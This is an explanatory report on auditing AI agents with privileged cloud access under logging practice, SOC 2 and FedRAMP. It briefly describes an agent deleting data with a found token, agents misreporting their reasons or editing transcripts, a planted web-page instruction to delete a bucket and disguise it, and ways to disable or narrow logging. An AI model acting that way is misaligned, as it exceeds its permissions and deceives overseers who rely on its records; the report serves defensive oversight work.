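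A separate decision log fills this gap if it records the facts that the decision point compared, the policy version, the decision and any approval. Some of this logging is also off by default. AWS's *Logging data events* classes activity on AgentCore gateways and on the policy stores of Verified Permissions, AWS's service for evaluating Cedar policies, as data events, which are not logged by default. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times an agent has used each approval. An agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can act on one approval several times, with a new single-use token each time. Without a count, each of those actions appears properly approved.

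The agent's stated reason is the weakest of the three as evidence of why the action happened. The model generates this explanation like any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches whatever led to the tool call. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport both what it read and why it acted, so in their design the surrounding software writes the records. An attacker can also supply the reason, for example by placing instructions in a web page for the agent to delete a bucket and log the deletion as routine cleanup.

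Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. Such a log would prove that the agent gave a certain reason at a certain time, but not that the reason was true. A stated reason is still a useful lead. If the agent wrote that the bucket was unused, an investigator can test whether it had a basis for saying so by checking whether it looked at the bucket's contents or recent traffic before deleting it.

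A record of what the agent read gives better evidence than a log of its tool calls alone. Shah and Kathrotia built software that labels each piece of text with its source and keeps the label when the agent summarises the text, stores it in memory or passes it to a helper. They tested it on 240 runs, half of which had a deliberately introduced fault. They found the step that caused the fault in 16.7% of the faulty runs when they used only the log of tool calls, and in 98.3% when they used the full records. The second figure fell to 48.3% when they removed the information about where text came from.

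They chose faults that arise largely between tool calls, which favours their own records, so these percentages would not apply to ordinary failures. The test does show that a complete list of an agent's actions can omit the cause of a failure. The labels show what information the model had when it acted, but not which part caused the action.

### Who can alter or switch off the log

This evidence is of little use if the agent, or someone controlling it, can change the log. AWS keeps the last 90 days of management events for every customer at no charge. To keep them longer, or to record data events, a customer sets up a "trail", which delivers events to a storage bucket. An intruder with enough permissions can tamper with this setup in several ways.

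The crudest way to avoid logging is to stop or delete the trail. That request is a management event, so it appears in the 90-day history under the identity that made it. A less obvious way is to narrow what the trail records. AWS lets customers save money by logging only selected operations, and this setting can exclude file deletions while the trail appears to work normally. The settings change is still recorded, but the deletions that follow are not.

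An intruder could also delete the log files from the bucket. Deleting a file is a data event, which is not logged by default, so there would be no record of who did it. Organisations can reduce this risk by sending logs to a bucket in a separate account that neither the agents nor their administrators can write to. They can also avoid giving agents permission to change logging, since the applications in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study that held such permissions did not need them.

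AWS offers integrity validation for log files, which helps a customer detect changes after delivery. Shah and Kathrotia's records rely on a common technique for this, called a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. Each record's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates it. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The chain reveals the edit but cannot prevent it or restore the original. Someone who controls the whole store could also recalculate every fingerprint from record 500 onwards, or cut off the end of the log. To detect that, the organisation has to sign the fingerprints with a key that person lacks or keep copies elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system for agents, the Agent Flight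 Recorder, that can publish its fingerprints on a public ledger.

A hash chain also covers only the events that reached the log. Shah and Kathrotia leave open the problems of an agent acting through an unlogged route and an attacker flooding the log with events. An agent's transcript on a developer's laptop is even weaker evidence, because an agent that can edit files there may be able to edit its own transcript.

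### Reviewing thousands of calls a day

Recording everything an agent does is cheap. Twenty agents that each make 5,000 calls a day produce about 3 million events a month. Delivering them all would cost about $3, plus storage, at the rate of $0.10 per 100,000 data events in AWS's pricing example. Shah and Kathrotia's more detailed records average about 524 bytes each, or half a megabyte per thousand. A thousand screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

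At ten seconds per log entry, a person would need almost 14 hours to read one agent's 5,000 daily calls. Reading a random sample of 100 calls would take 17 minutes, but the sample would have only a 2% chance of including the one deletion that mattered. When a company with this much activity cites log review to meet SOC 2's monitoring criteria or FedRAMP's logging controls, the review can only consist of software selecting entries and people reading a few of them.

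One way to select entries is by how unusual they are. CloudTrail Insights checks for abnormal rates of calls and errors. According to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*, it compares them with a baseline from the previous 28 days, which it recalculates every day. This could catch an agent stuck in a loop or copying files in bulk, but it would probably miss a single request that deletes a database, because one call hardly changes the rate. If an agent has overstepped every day for a month, the baseline will already include that behaviour.

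Choosing which events to review by their consequences suits privileged actions better. CloudTrail marks each event as read-only or not, so a reviewer can set aside the read-only calls, which are most of them, and then pick out deletions and changes to permissions or logging. If 5,000 calls include ten such actions, a person can spend several minutes comparing each one with the request and the approval. Reading can also do harm, as when an agent copies salary records, so the organisation also needs alerts on reads from the few stores that hold sensitive data.

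Reviewers can also work by task instead of by call. If every entry has a session identifier, software can gather the 200 calls that belong to one ticket, and a person can judge whether the result matches the request in the ticket. A model could write a summary, as AWS's virtual desktop service does, but somebody would still have to check it against the entries. Models have also been poor at tracing failures. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failure logs from teams of agents in which the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

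This kind of review takes place after the action, however good the selection is. At PocketOS, even an alert that reached an engineer within a minute would have arrived too late to stop the deletion.

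## What a SOC 2 examination checks

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reviews settings, approvals and logs after the event to judge whether a company's controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover access by software as well as by people, so they apply to an agent that can delete customers' data if the agent is part of the system that the report covers.

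A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria on privileged access belong to a common set that applies to all five, so practically every report includes them.

### Criteria, points of focus and controls

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out criteria, the outcomes a company has to achieve. Under each criterion it lists points of focus, characteristics that may help managers design controls and auditors assess them. The company writes its own controls.

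| Level | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion (CC6.2) | AICPA | The company removes a user's credentials once it no longer authorises their access |
| Point of focus | AICPA | The company periodically looks for people who have credentials they shouldn't have |
| Control | The company | The security team reviews every administrator role each quarter |

The auditor tests the quarterly review, then judges whether it and the company's other controls satisfy CC6.2. According to the AICPA, using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed", and managers may adapt a point of focus or replace it with something that better suits their circumstances.

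Companies also have a large say in what counts as success in a SOC 2 examination, because their objectives are their commitments to customers and the requirements they have set for their systems. ATPI (2025), a travel company that published its report, describes the controls it "has designed, implemented, and operated" to meet its commitments. Two companies could run the same agent with the same permissions, have different controls and both receive a favourable opinion. If only one of them has promised customers that a person approves every deletion of their data, its auditor will look for a control that ensures this.

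The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the points on access now encourage companies to consider system and service accounts as well as those of employees and contractors. That is the closest the current guidance comes to covering agents. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. This is closer to the AICPA's text than Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, which contradicts the AICPA's own explanation by calling the revisions "new control requirements". A company that ignores an obviously relevant point may still have to show its auditor that it met the criterion some other way.

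### One date or a whole period

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, but not on whether the controls worked. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months. It adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

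Suppose a company introduces a rule on 1 March requiring a manager to approve each temporary administrator grant. In a Type 1 report dated 2 March, the auditor could find the rule well designed even if every manager ignored it from 3 March. For a Type 2 report covering March to August, the auditor would have to check whether managers followed it.

Even a Type 2 opinion is not a guarantee. The auditor of OneTrust, a compliance software company, sought "reasonable assurance" that the controls were suitable and effective "in all material respects". An auditor can find that several permissions were granted without approval, list them as exceptions and still give a favourable opinion if other controls compensated for them. Customers who read only the opinion will miss those exceptions. The system description is where customers can check whether the report covers the company's agents.

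### How auditors test a control

Auditors have four main ways to test the rule about temporary grants.

| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks a manager how approvals work | The manager may describe the official procedure instead of the usual practice |
| Observation | Watches a manager deal with a request | People tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching |
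| Inspection | Reads the approvals and compares their times with the grants | A record does not show how much thought the manager gave to the request |
| Reperformance | Repeats the check independently, for example by submitting a test request | The result applies to the settings in force that day |

Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control worked, so auditors combine it with at least one of the other methods. The right combination depends on the control and the criterion.

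### The criteria on privileged access

CC6.1, the broadest of these criteria, requires companies to protect their information with "logical access security software, infrastructure, and architectures", but does not prescribe any particular kind. An auditor would typically ask for a list of the identities that can reach customer data, the policies that restrict them and an explanation of how each identity authenticates. To test this, the auditor might inspect the cloud settings, watch an engineer sign in, and have someone send a request from an identity that should not have access. Under one point of focus in the 2020 version, a company registers and authorises software before giving it credentials, and removes the credentials when the software is no longer in use. An agent's own identity is easy to list, but a forgotten token in a file, like the one the agent at PocketOS found, is not, and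 sampling the listed identities will not reveal it.

Under CC6.2, a company registers and authorises new users before giving them access, and removes their credentials when they are no longer authorised. The auditor can sample the identities created during the period and look for an approval dated before each was created. To test removals, the auditor can compare a list of retired agents and departed employees with the accounts that still work. Because the criterion is about authorising the user, an agent that fetches a new one-hour token 720 times a month needs only one authorisation.

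CC6.3 covers what users may do once they have access. Under it, companies grant, change and remove access based on roles, responsibilities or the design of the system, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". An auditor can ask why an agent has an administrator role and inspect the answer, but because the wording is only "giving consideration to", a company that weighed least privilege and chose a broad role for practical reasons can argue that it complied. For segregation of duties, the auditor can inspect who may approve requests and who may change the list of approvers, then reperform the control by having a requester try to approve their own request. A point of focus under a related criterion, CC5.1, lets companies use other controls where segregation is not practical. For example, a small company whose only engineer both runs the agent and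 approves its requests might have the chief executive read a weekly list of changes.

Many companies use access reviews as evidence for both CC6.2 and CC6.3. An auditor inspects the list the reviewer used, the decisions, the date, and proof that someone carried out the removals. The auditor should also check that the list is complete, since a review of employees' accounts leaves out every agent. Even with a complete list, the agent with 42 permissions for ten tasks would pass.

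A list of active permissions can easily miss temporary grants. If an agent gets its administrator role through forty 15-minute grants a month, a list taken at a random moment has only a 1.4% chance of showing that role. A reviewer who works from a list that misses the role will conclude that the agent has no privileged access. To find the access, the reviewer needs the history of grants and a list of who is eligible for each role.

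Under CC7.2, companies monitor their systems for anomalies that may point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and analyse them to decide whether they are security events. Under CC7.3, they then work out whether an event caused or could cause a failure to meet their objectives. The auditor would ask for the alert rules, the logging settings and the tickets that alerts produced, and would check a sample of tickets to see whether someone investigated. Triggering a harmless test alert is a simple form of reperformance. The 2020 points of focus include detecting "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", but nothing equivalent for authorised software that goes beyond its task. An agent's unrequested deletion could count as an error under CC7.2 itself, but the company's tools would still have to flag it as an anomaly, and they usually don't flag a single permitted request.

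CC8.1 requires companies to authorise, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. An auditor usually selects a sample of changes that reached the live system and inspects the request, test results and approval for each. According to Wolf & Company, the 2022 points of focus include making sure nobody approves or tests their own work. An auditor checking a sample would still miss an engineer who approves a change that they told an agent to write.

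An agent's operators may switch to a new model, reword its instructions, add a tool or loosen a policy, and any of these changes can alter what the agent does with the same permissions. These changes seem to fall within CC8.1 as changes to software or procedures. A company that tracks only code changes may have no record of them, and if the supplier updates the model without notice, the company may have nothing to approve.

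### What a sample of 25 can find

Suppose managers should have approved 4,000 temporary grants during the year. The auditor cannot read them all and picks 25 at random, a common sample size for a control that operates many times a day. If a share p of all grants lack approval, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the grants lack approval, the chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The auditor would most likely see 25 proper approvals and report no exceptions, although 40 people or programs had received administrator access without approval. If 10% lack approval, the chance is 93%.

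| Share of grants without approval | Sample of 25 finds at least one | Sample of 60 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% |

If all 25 sampled grants have approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the 4,000 lack one. Lowering that figure to 1% would take a sample of 299 with none missing. Sampling is a poor way to find one disastrous grant, but its purpose is to test whether people generally follow a procedure, and a sample of 25 will probably reveal a problem if managers skip every tenth approval.

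The list an auditor samples from can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 grants bypassed the approval system and have no ticket. If the auditor samples 25 tickets, every one will show an approval, and the same would be true if the auditor checked all 3,600. To find the other 400, the auditor has to start from the cloud provider's record of role changes and work back to the approvals. The same problem arises under CC8.1 when an agent edits a live database directly, because the edit doesn't appear in the list of deployments.

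### When an agent makes millions of decisions

Twenty agents that each make 5,000 calls a day make about 18 million in six months. If one call in 10,000 breaks the company's rules, that is 1,800 violations, and a random sample of 25 calls has a 0.25% chance of including one. That chance depends on the violation rate, so it would be the same with 100,000 calls and ten violations. But at the agents' volume, a rate far too low for such a sample to detect now produces a large number of violations. The auditor would need to check about 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

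Software can test all 18 million instead. If the rule is that every deletion needs an approval, a program can match each deletion in the log with an approval record and list the ones that have none. This would find all 1,800 violations if they were all unapproved deletions and the log was complete. AWS does not log file deletions by default, so the auditor would first have to check the logging settings for the whole period. A program can also check only rules that can be expressed as a match between records, so it cannot determine whether a user who asked for a tidy-up wanted a particular file deleted.

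An auditor could also test the mechanism that makes the decisions. A program that applies a fixed rule should treat every request the same way, so auditors have long tested automated controls differently from manual ones, and one or two tests may be enough. For the Cedar policy on restarting servers, an auditor could read the text, submit a restart of a staging server and another of a production server, and confirm that the gateway allows one and refuses the other. The auditor would then check under CC8.1 that nobody changed the policy or switched the gateway to log-only mode during the period.

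This reasoning does not apply to a model that approves actions, because a small change in wording can change its answer. A single test would show only how it handled that request. Sampling its past decisions would not help much either, since nearly all of them concern harmless actions. But an auditor could give the approver requests known to be unauthorised, in a test environment with the same settings as the live system. If the approver misses 10% of unauthorised actions, there is a 93% chance that it will wrongly approve at least one of 25 such requests. Sampling works well here because the approver should block every request in the sample. The auditor would need requests that resemble the company's real work, and would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

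Neither kind of sampling shows whether human approval is an effective safeguard. Paid testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands. If the company's control were "a person approves each command", an auditor who inspected those approvals would find a person's name and a time on every one, and would report no exceptions.

### What vendors say SOC 2 requires

Companies that sell access products often describe SOC 2 as stricter and more specific than it is. Two examples are *How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (McGladrey, 2026), on Teleport's blog, and *SOC 2 for non-human identities*, by hoop.dev, which makes a gateway that records and approves commands.

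| Claim | What the AICPA's 2020 text contains |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 expects privileged actions to be "attributable to an accountable individual", so the lack of a human request is a major gap (McGladrey) | No criterion on access or changes calls for a human request behind each action. A point of focus under CC6.1 covers identifying software as well as people |
| CC6.2 calls for regular review of permissions (McGladrey) | CC6.2 covers authorising users and removing credentials. Periodic review is a point of focus |
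| To comply with CC7.2 and CC7.3, companies should keep logs in immutable storage for at least a year (McGladrey) | Neither the two criteria nor their points of focus mention immutable storage or a retention period |
| Auditors expect evidence that someone authorised every access request and reviewed privileged commands (hoop.dev) | CC6.3 covers authorising access, not each use of it. CC7.2 covers monitoring for anomalies, and a point of focus suggests filtering them |

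The SOC 2 criteria support expecting that somebody authorised a program's access and that, under a point of focus for CC5.3, managers or other designated staff are responsible for the controls. They don't support expecting a human request for each action. A nightly backup runs with privileged access and nobody requests each run. If that were a major gap, hardly any cloud company could pass. An agent with a named owner, an authorised role and its own log can meet the same standard without a person requesting each call.

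McGladrey may still be right about how some auditors react, even though the criteria are a separate matter. An auditor who finds a deleted database and a log entry for a shared service account will reasonably ask who was responsible. Much of the advice is also good security practice. Keeping logs for a year where an agent cannot alter them would help any investigation. hoop.dev is also right that a cloud provider's permission policies don't read the contents of a database command, but it goes too far in concluding that a company cannot satisfy auditors with those policies alone, since CC6.1 leaves the choice of architecture to the company.

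These claims can become true if a company copies them into its own list of controls. Once it has written that "a person reviews every privileged command", the auditor will test whether that happens. A company whose agents issue thousands of commands a day will either fail its own control or have people click through reviews to satisfy it. A control that it can carry out, such as reviewing every deletion and every change to permissions within a day, would give its customers better evidence.

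### New guidance on AI

The AICPA has proposed to replace the criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It would also add points of focus on AI, including governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions. Prompt manipulation covers the planted instructions that have led agents to misuse their permissions, and automated decisions could well include a model's approvals. Unless the AICPA changes how it treats points of focus, these additions will illustrate good controls without obliging companies to adopt them.

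The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Until then, most reports will use the 2017 criteria. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a second proposal, on how a company describes its system in the report. This may matter as much to customers as the first proposal, because they can learn about an agent from the report only if the company has described it.

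Audit firms have begun to advise clients on the subject, mostly in general terms. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast notice, lists questions for auditors, such as when a company's use of AI is relevant to an examination and whether the audit team knows enough about it. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) is more direct, but it concerns SOC 1 reports, which cover controls relevant to customers' financial statements. It warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents that vendors build into their software, because customers may be unable to see or control how a vendor governs its model. The same reason applies to SOC 2.

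*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. An ordinary SOC 2 report does not include AIUC-1, so a customer who wants assurance about a supplier's agents should ask whether the supplier has the combined certification.

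### The quality of SOC 2 reports

All of this assumes that the auditor does the work properly. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and it usually wants a report quickly because a customer is waiting for one. Some audit firms and software suppliers compete on speed. In February 2026 the *Journal of Accountancy*, the AICPA's magazine, published an article titled "Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility".

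The AICPA's response relies on peer review, in which accountants from one firm examine the work of another. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 examinations and contact the lead reviewers early, starting from 1 June 2026. Staff would send the reviewers that article and other guidance, and help them choose which engagements to examine. A firm with poor results may have to revise its quality procedures or have an outsider review completed engagements. This could improve later reports, but it comes too late for customers who have already relied on a bad one.

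CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA also told reviewers that risk assessments and tests should fit each organisation. That advice matters especially for agents. A supplier of compliance software can give hundreds of clients the same list of controls, including quarterly reviews of employee accounts and approvals for code changes. An auditor who tests only that list may do every test correctly without asking whether the client has an agent with an administrator role.

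The AICPA has proposed changes to the general standards that govern SOC 2 examinations, and took comments until 30 June 2026 (Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*). Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the drafts strengthen provisions on evidence and risk assessment, and that the AICPA had not issued a final standard by 22 August. The risk assessment provisions could lead an auditor to ask about AI agents that a standard list of controls omits.

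## What FedRAMP requires and assesses

FedRAMP publishes its own list of security practices, whereas a SOC 2 examination tests controls that a company has written for itself. A cloud provider that wants to sell to US agencies has to show how it meets the FedRAMP practices that apply. Most of these practices predate AI agents and don't mention them, but several cover software that acts for a person.

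FedRAMP assesses the provider's service, but not everything an agency does with it. If a provider uses an AI agent to maintain its database service, the assessment covers that agent's access to federal data. An agency that runs its own agent on the service has to judge the risk. FedRAMP advises agencies to document what they configure and operate themselves, along with any extra controls they need.

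FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization", although the law keeps the older word. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people believed that a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

### Two routes and four classes

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on 4 July and offer two routes to certification. Rev5 uses the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. 20x uses Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a provider's security should achieve. According to FedRAMP (2026), Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans and 20x mainly on measured outcomes. For an agent with an administrator role, a Rev5 provider would document who reviews the role and how often, while a 20x provider might report how many hours the agent held the role last month.

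On both routes, an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP typically checks the service before its first certification and every year afterwards. FedRAMP makes the final assessment.

FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5. *Important Deadlines* gives 11 June 2027 as the end of new applications, and existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028. Their holders must still adopt the new rules by 1 January 2027, according to *Propelling Change* (2026). Any service not fully following those rules when the grace periods end on 1 February 2028 will lose its certification.

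Each route has classes, which replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels. FedRAMP (2026) says Class B is an updated version of Low and Class C replaces Moderate. FedRAMP elsewhere writes "Class D (High)".

| Class | Former level | Uses for which FedRAMP presumes it is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (it replaces the "FedRAMP Ready" status) | Pilots, testing and uses with very little risk |
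| B | Low | Most low-impact agency systems |
| C | Moderate | Most low-impact and moderate-impact agency systems |
| D | High | Most agency systems at any impact level |

FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat classes as one-for-one replacements for impact levels. An impact level describes how much harm an agency would suffer if its system failed, while a class describes how much information a provider supplies about its security. FedRAMP also says that a class does not indicate how secure a service is, so a Class B provider could restrict its agents more tightly than a Class D provider does. Under Rev5, however, providers in higher classes must also meet more controls, so the class does affect what a provider must do about an agent's access.

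A provider can apply for FedRAMP Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report. FedRAMP (2026) requires the complete report and verified documentation of the audit engagement, which should make it harder to submit a fabricated audit. These documents would not reveal that the auditor had overlooked an agent. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

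The 20x route was due to open to Class A on 3 August 2026 and to Classes B and C on 31 August. FedRAMP planned to pilot 20x for Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, a provider outside the pilot has to use Rev5 to reach Class D.

### The Rev5 controls on privileged access

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* lists the controls for each class and marks the ones an assessor must check every year. The controls below are the most directly relevant to agents with powerful permissions. A number in brackets indicates an enhancement, which adds to a basic control.

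| Control | What the provider has to do | Classes | Marked for yearly assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Document which duties to separate and set permissions to match | C, D | No |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | C, D | Yes |
| AC-6(7), privilege review | Review the privileges of chosen roles and remove those no longer needed | C, D | No |
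| AC-6(9), logging of privileged functions | Log every use of a privileged function | C, D | No |
| AC-17(4), privileged commands | Allow them by remote access only for stated needs, with evidence that someone can assess | C, D | No |
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to log and explain why they are enough to investigate an incident | B, C, D | Yes |
| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, the source, the outcome and the identities involved | B, C, D | Yes |
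| AU-6, log review | Look for unusual activity and report it | B, C, D | Yes |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep "irrefutable evidence" of who performed certain actions | D | Yes |
| AU-12, record generation | Produce the records chosen under AU-2 | B, C, D | Yes |

A Class B provider does not have to meet the least-privilege control. It still has to approve new accounts, specify their privileges and enforce them, under AC-2 and AC-3. But it could approve an administrator role for an agent that only needs to read one table, and no Rev5 control at that class requires a narrower role.

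A provider must meet the unmarked controls all year, even though FedRAMP doesn't require a yearly check of them. An assessor could therefore confirm each year that staff read the logs without confirming that anyone reviewed the agents' privileges. The gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because AC-2, which FedRAMP marks for yearly assessment in Classes B, C and D, includes a review of accounts. An assessor who assesses AC-2 and AC-6 properly will probably ask about privileges too. If a provider lists privileged functions among its AU-2 events, assessors will also check that logging every year.

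### How the controls apply to an agent

AC-6 covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which includes an agent working for a signed-in engineer. It is less clear whether an agent doing overnight maintenance on its own authority is acting for a user. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in FedRAMP's *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5*, applies least privilege to system processes in general, which removes most of the doubt about whether the control covers such an agent.

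The wording of AC-6 does not settle how narrow the access has to be. It permits access that is necessary for "assigned organizational tasks", in the plural. The role with 42 permissions for ten kinds of task could satisfy this, because each permission is necessary for one of the tasks. A stricter reading would allow only the six permissions that the current task needs, but a provider that chose the broader reading would have a reasonable defence.

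AC-6(10), which applies to Classes C and D, requires providers to stop non-privileged users from executing privileged functions. Suppose a support clerk does not have permission to delete a database but can send instructions to an agent that does. If an assessor signs in as the clerk and tries to delete a test database directly, the cloud will refuse. The assessor should also ask the agent to delete it, because the clerk could use the agent to get around that refusal.

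AC-6(8) bars software from running with higher privileges than the user who runs it, which would stop the clerk's agent from using an administrator role. The control applies only to Class D. FedRAMP applies it to all software except what the provider explicitly documents, so a provider can exempt an agent by listing it as an exception, though an agency could then find the exemption in the documentation.

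AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals". In its discussion of the control, NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious acts by someone working alone, and recommends that staff who administer access not also administer audit functions. A provider that lists only its employees' duties could miss an agent that can both change roles and switch off logging. Whoever instructs that agent effectively holds both powers, so the list should include the agent's permissions under the name of the person or team that controls it.

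AC-17(4) comes closest to regulating individual commands, but it doesn't require a decision on each one. The provider defines the needs for which it allows privileged commands by remote access. If one of these is "restoring failed servers", an agent could send a thousand commands under that one documented need. The control also applies only to remote access, so it may not cover an agent that runs entirely inside the provider's network.

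### Who decides how often to review

Many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review privileges. FedRAMP used to set many of these values itself, but under the 2026 rules it has removed most of them and expects providers to choose their own.

The table compares some earlier values with the current rules. The AC-2 values come from FedRAMP's earlier High baseline, and Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* gives the same 24-hour limit for temporary accounts. The AC-6(7) value comes from a copy of the Moderate baseline in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Review of User Privileges (M)(H)*.

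| Control | Earlier value | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, review of accounts with privileged access | Monthly | The provider decides |
| AC-2, review of other accounts | Every six months | The provider decides |
| AC-2(2), disabling of temporary and emergency accounts | Within 24 hours of last use | The provider decides |
| AC-6(7), review of all users with privileges | At least once a year | The provider decides |

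In an earlier request for comment, FedRAMP proposed a smaller change. It would have left the audit and accountability controls unchanged, kept a fixed limit on how many sessions an account can have open at once, and added a limit of one session for top-level administrators. The final rules leave the session limits to the provider as well.

The interval matters more for an agent than for a person because an agent does more in the meantime. If an agent making c calls a day receives a role it doesn't need just after a review, and the next review is d days later, it can make up to

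calls before the next review = c × d

An agent that makes 5,000 calls a day would make 150,000 calls between monthly reviews and about 1.8 million between yearly ones. Most of those calls would not use the unnecessary role, but any of them could.

FedRAMP made the change so that providers would compete on quality instead of choosing the longest interval it allows. This makes sense for agents, since software can compare every agent's permissions with an approved list each day, which is much better than a person reading a spreadsheet each month. However, some providers may choose a longer interval than before. Each provider has to explain its choices in a Security Decision Record, which replaces the old security plan, and the rules rely on agencies to notice longer intervals there. An agency that looks only for the certification will not know whether the provider reviews its agents daily or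 every two years.

Older advice will circulate for some time, and FedRAMP warns that guides from before 2026 are "almost certain to cause confusion". A provider that follows older advice may do more than FedRAMP now requires, which does no harm, but a vendor that still presents monthly reviews as a FedRAMP rule is out of date.

### How an assessor can check the controls

Under CA-2, the control on assessments, an assessor determines whether controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing mechanisms. For agents, assessing privilege review and the logging of privileged functions could look like this.

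| Method | AC-6(7), privilege review | AC-6(9), logging of privileged functions |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | The agents' roles and permissions, past reviews, and records of removed permissions | The list of privileged functions, the logging settings and a sample of log entries |
| Interview | The reviewers, about how they decide whether an agent still needs a permission | Administrators, about who can change the logging settings |
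| Test | Give a test agent a permission it does not need and see whether the review tool flags it | Have an agent perform a harmless privileged action and look for it in the log |

The test for AC-6(7) works only if the provider uses software for its reviews. If people do the reviews, the assessor has to rely on records and interviews, and should check that the list the reviewers use includes the agents.

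The result for AC-6(9) depends on what the provider counts as a privileged function. Suppose the assessor has an agent empty and delete a test bucket on AWS. AWS's default log omits the file deletions. The control has still worked if the provider's list of privileged functions includes only changes to infrastructure, but it has failed if the list includes destroying customers' data. The assessor therefore has to question the list before running the test.

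FedRAMP defines a privileged account as one that gives administrative powers beyond those of normal users, in a way that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An agent that can delete customers' files seems to have such an account, whatever the provider calls the account. However, FedRAMP says levels of privilege "may vary wildly" and does not list which functions count as privileged.

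### Evidence of who acted

Under the logging controls, a provider chooses which event types to log (AU-2) and must generate records of them (AU-12) with the contents listed in AU-3. If the provider leaves file deletions off its AU-2 list, AU-12 does not require records of them. However, the provider must explain why the chosen events are enough to investigate an incident, and one whose agents can delete files would struggle to justify omitting deletions.

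AU-3 requires log entries to identify the people, programs and objects associated with an event, but not to give a reason for it. An entry that gives only the name of a role shared by five agents arguably identifies the subject, so a provider could claim to comply even though nobody can tell which agent acted. An enhancement for Classes C and D, AU-3(1), lets the provider decide what else to record. The agent's session identifier and the ticket it was working on would fit well here, but the provider has to think of adding them.

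AU-10 is much more demanding. It requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed certain actions. FedRAMP still specifies those actions itself, and they must include at least adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. A log entry with only Alice's access key would fall well short of this requirement. An entry that names both Alice and her agent, using names from the sign-in service, would come much closer. Because AU-10 covers approvals, a provider would also struggle to meet it if an agent could approve its own requests under an engineer's identity.

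Only Class D providers have to meet AU-10, AU-9(2) and AU-9(3). AU-9(2) requires a copy of the logs on a physically separate system, and AU-9(3) requires cryptographic protection for logs. AU-9 still requires Class B and C providers to protect their logs from unauthorised changes, but they can choose how.

Log review under AU-6 also falls under FedRAMP's rules on vulnerabilities, whose definition of a vulnerability includes misconfigurations and gaps in meeting a control. If a review shows that an agent holds an administrator role it never needed, a Class C or D provider should probably treat the role as a vulnerability and track it until someone removes it.

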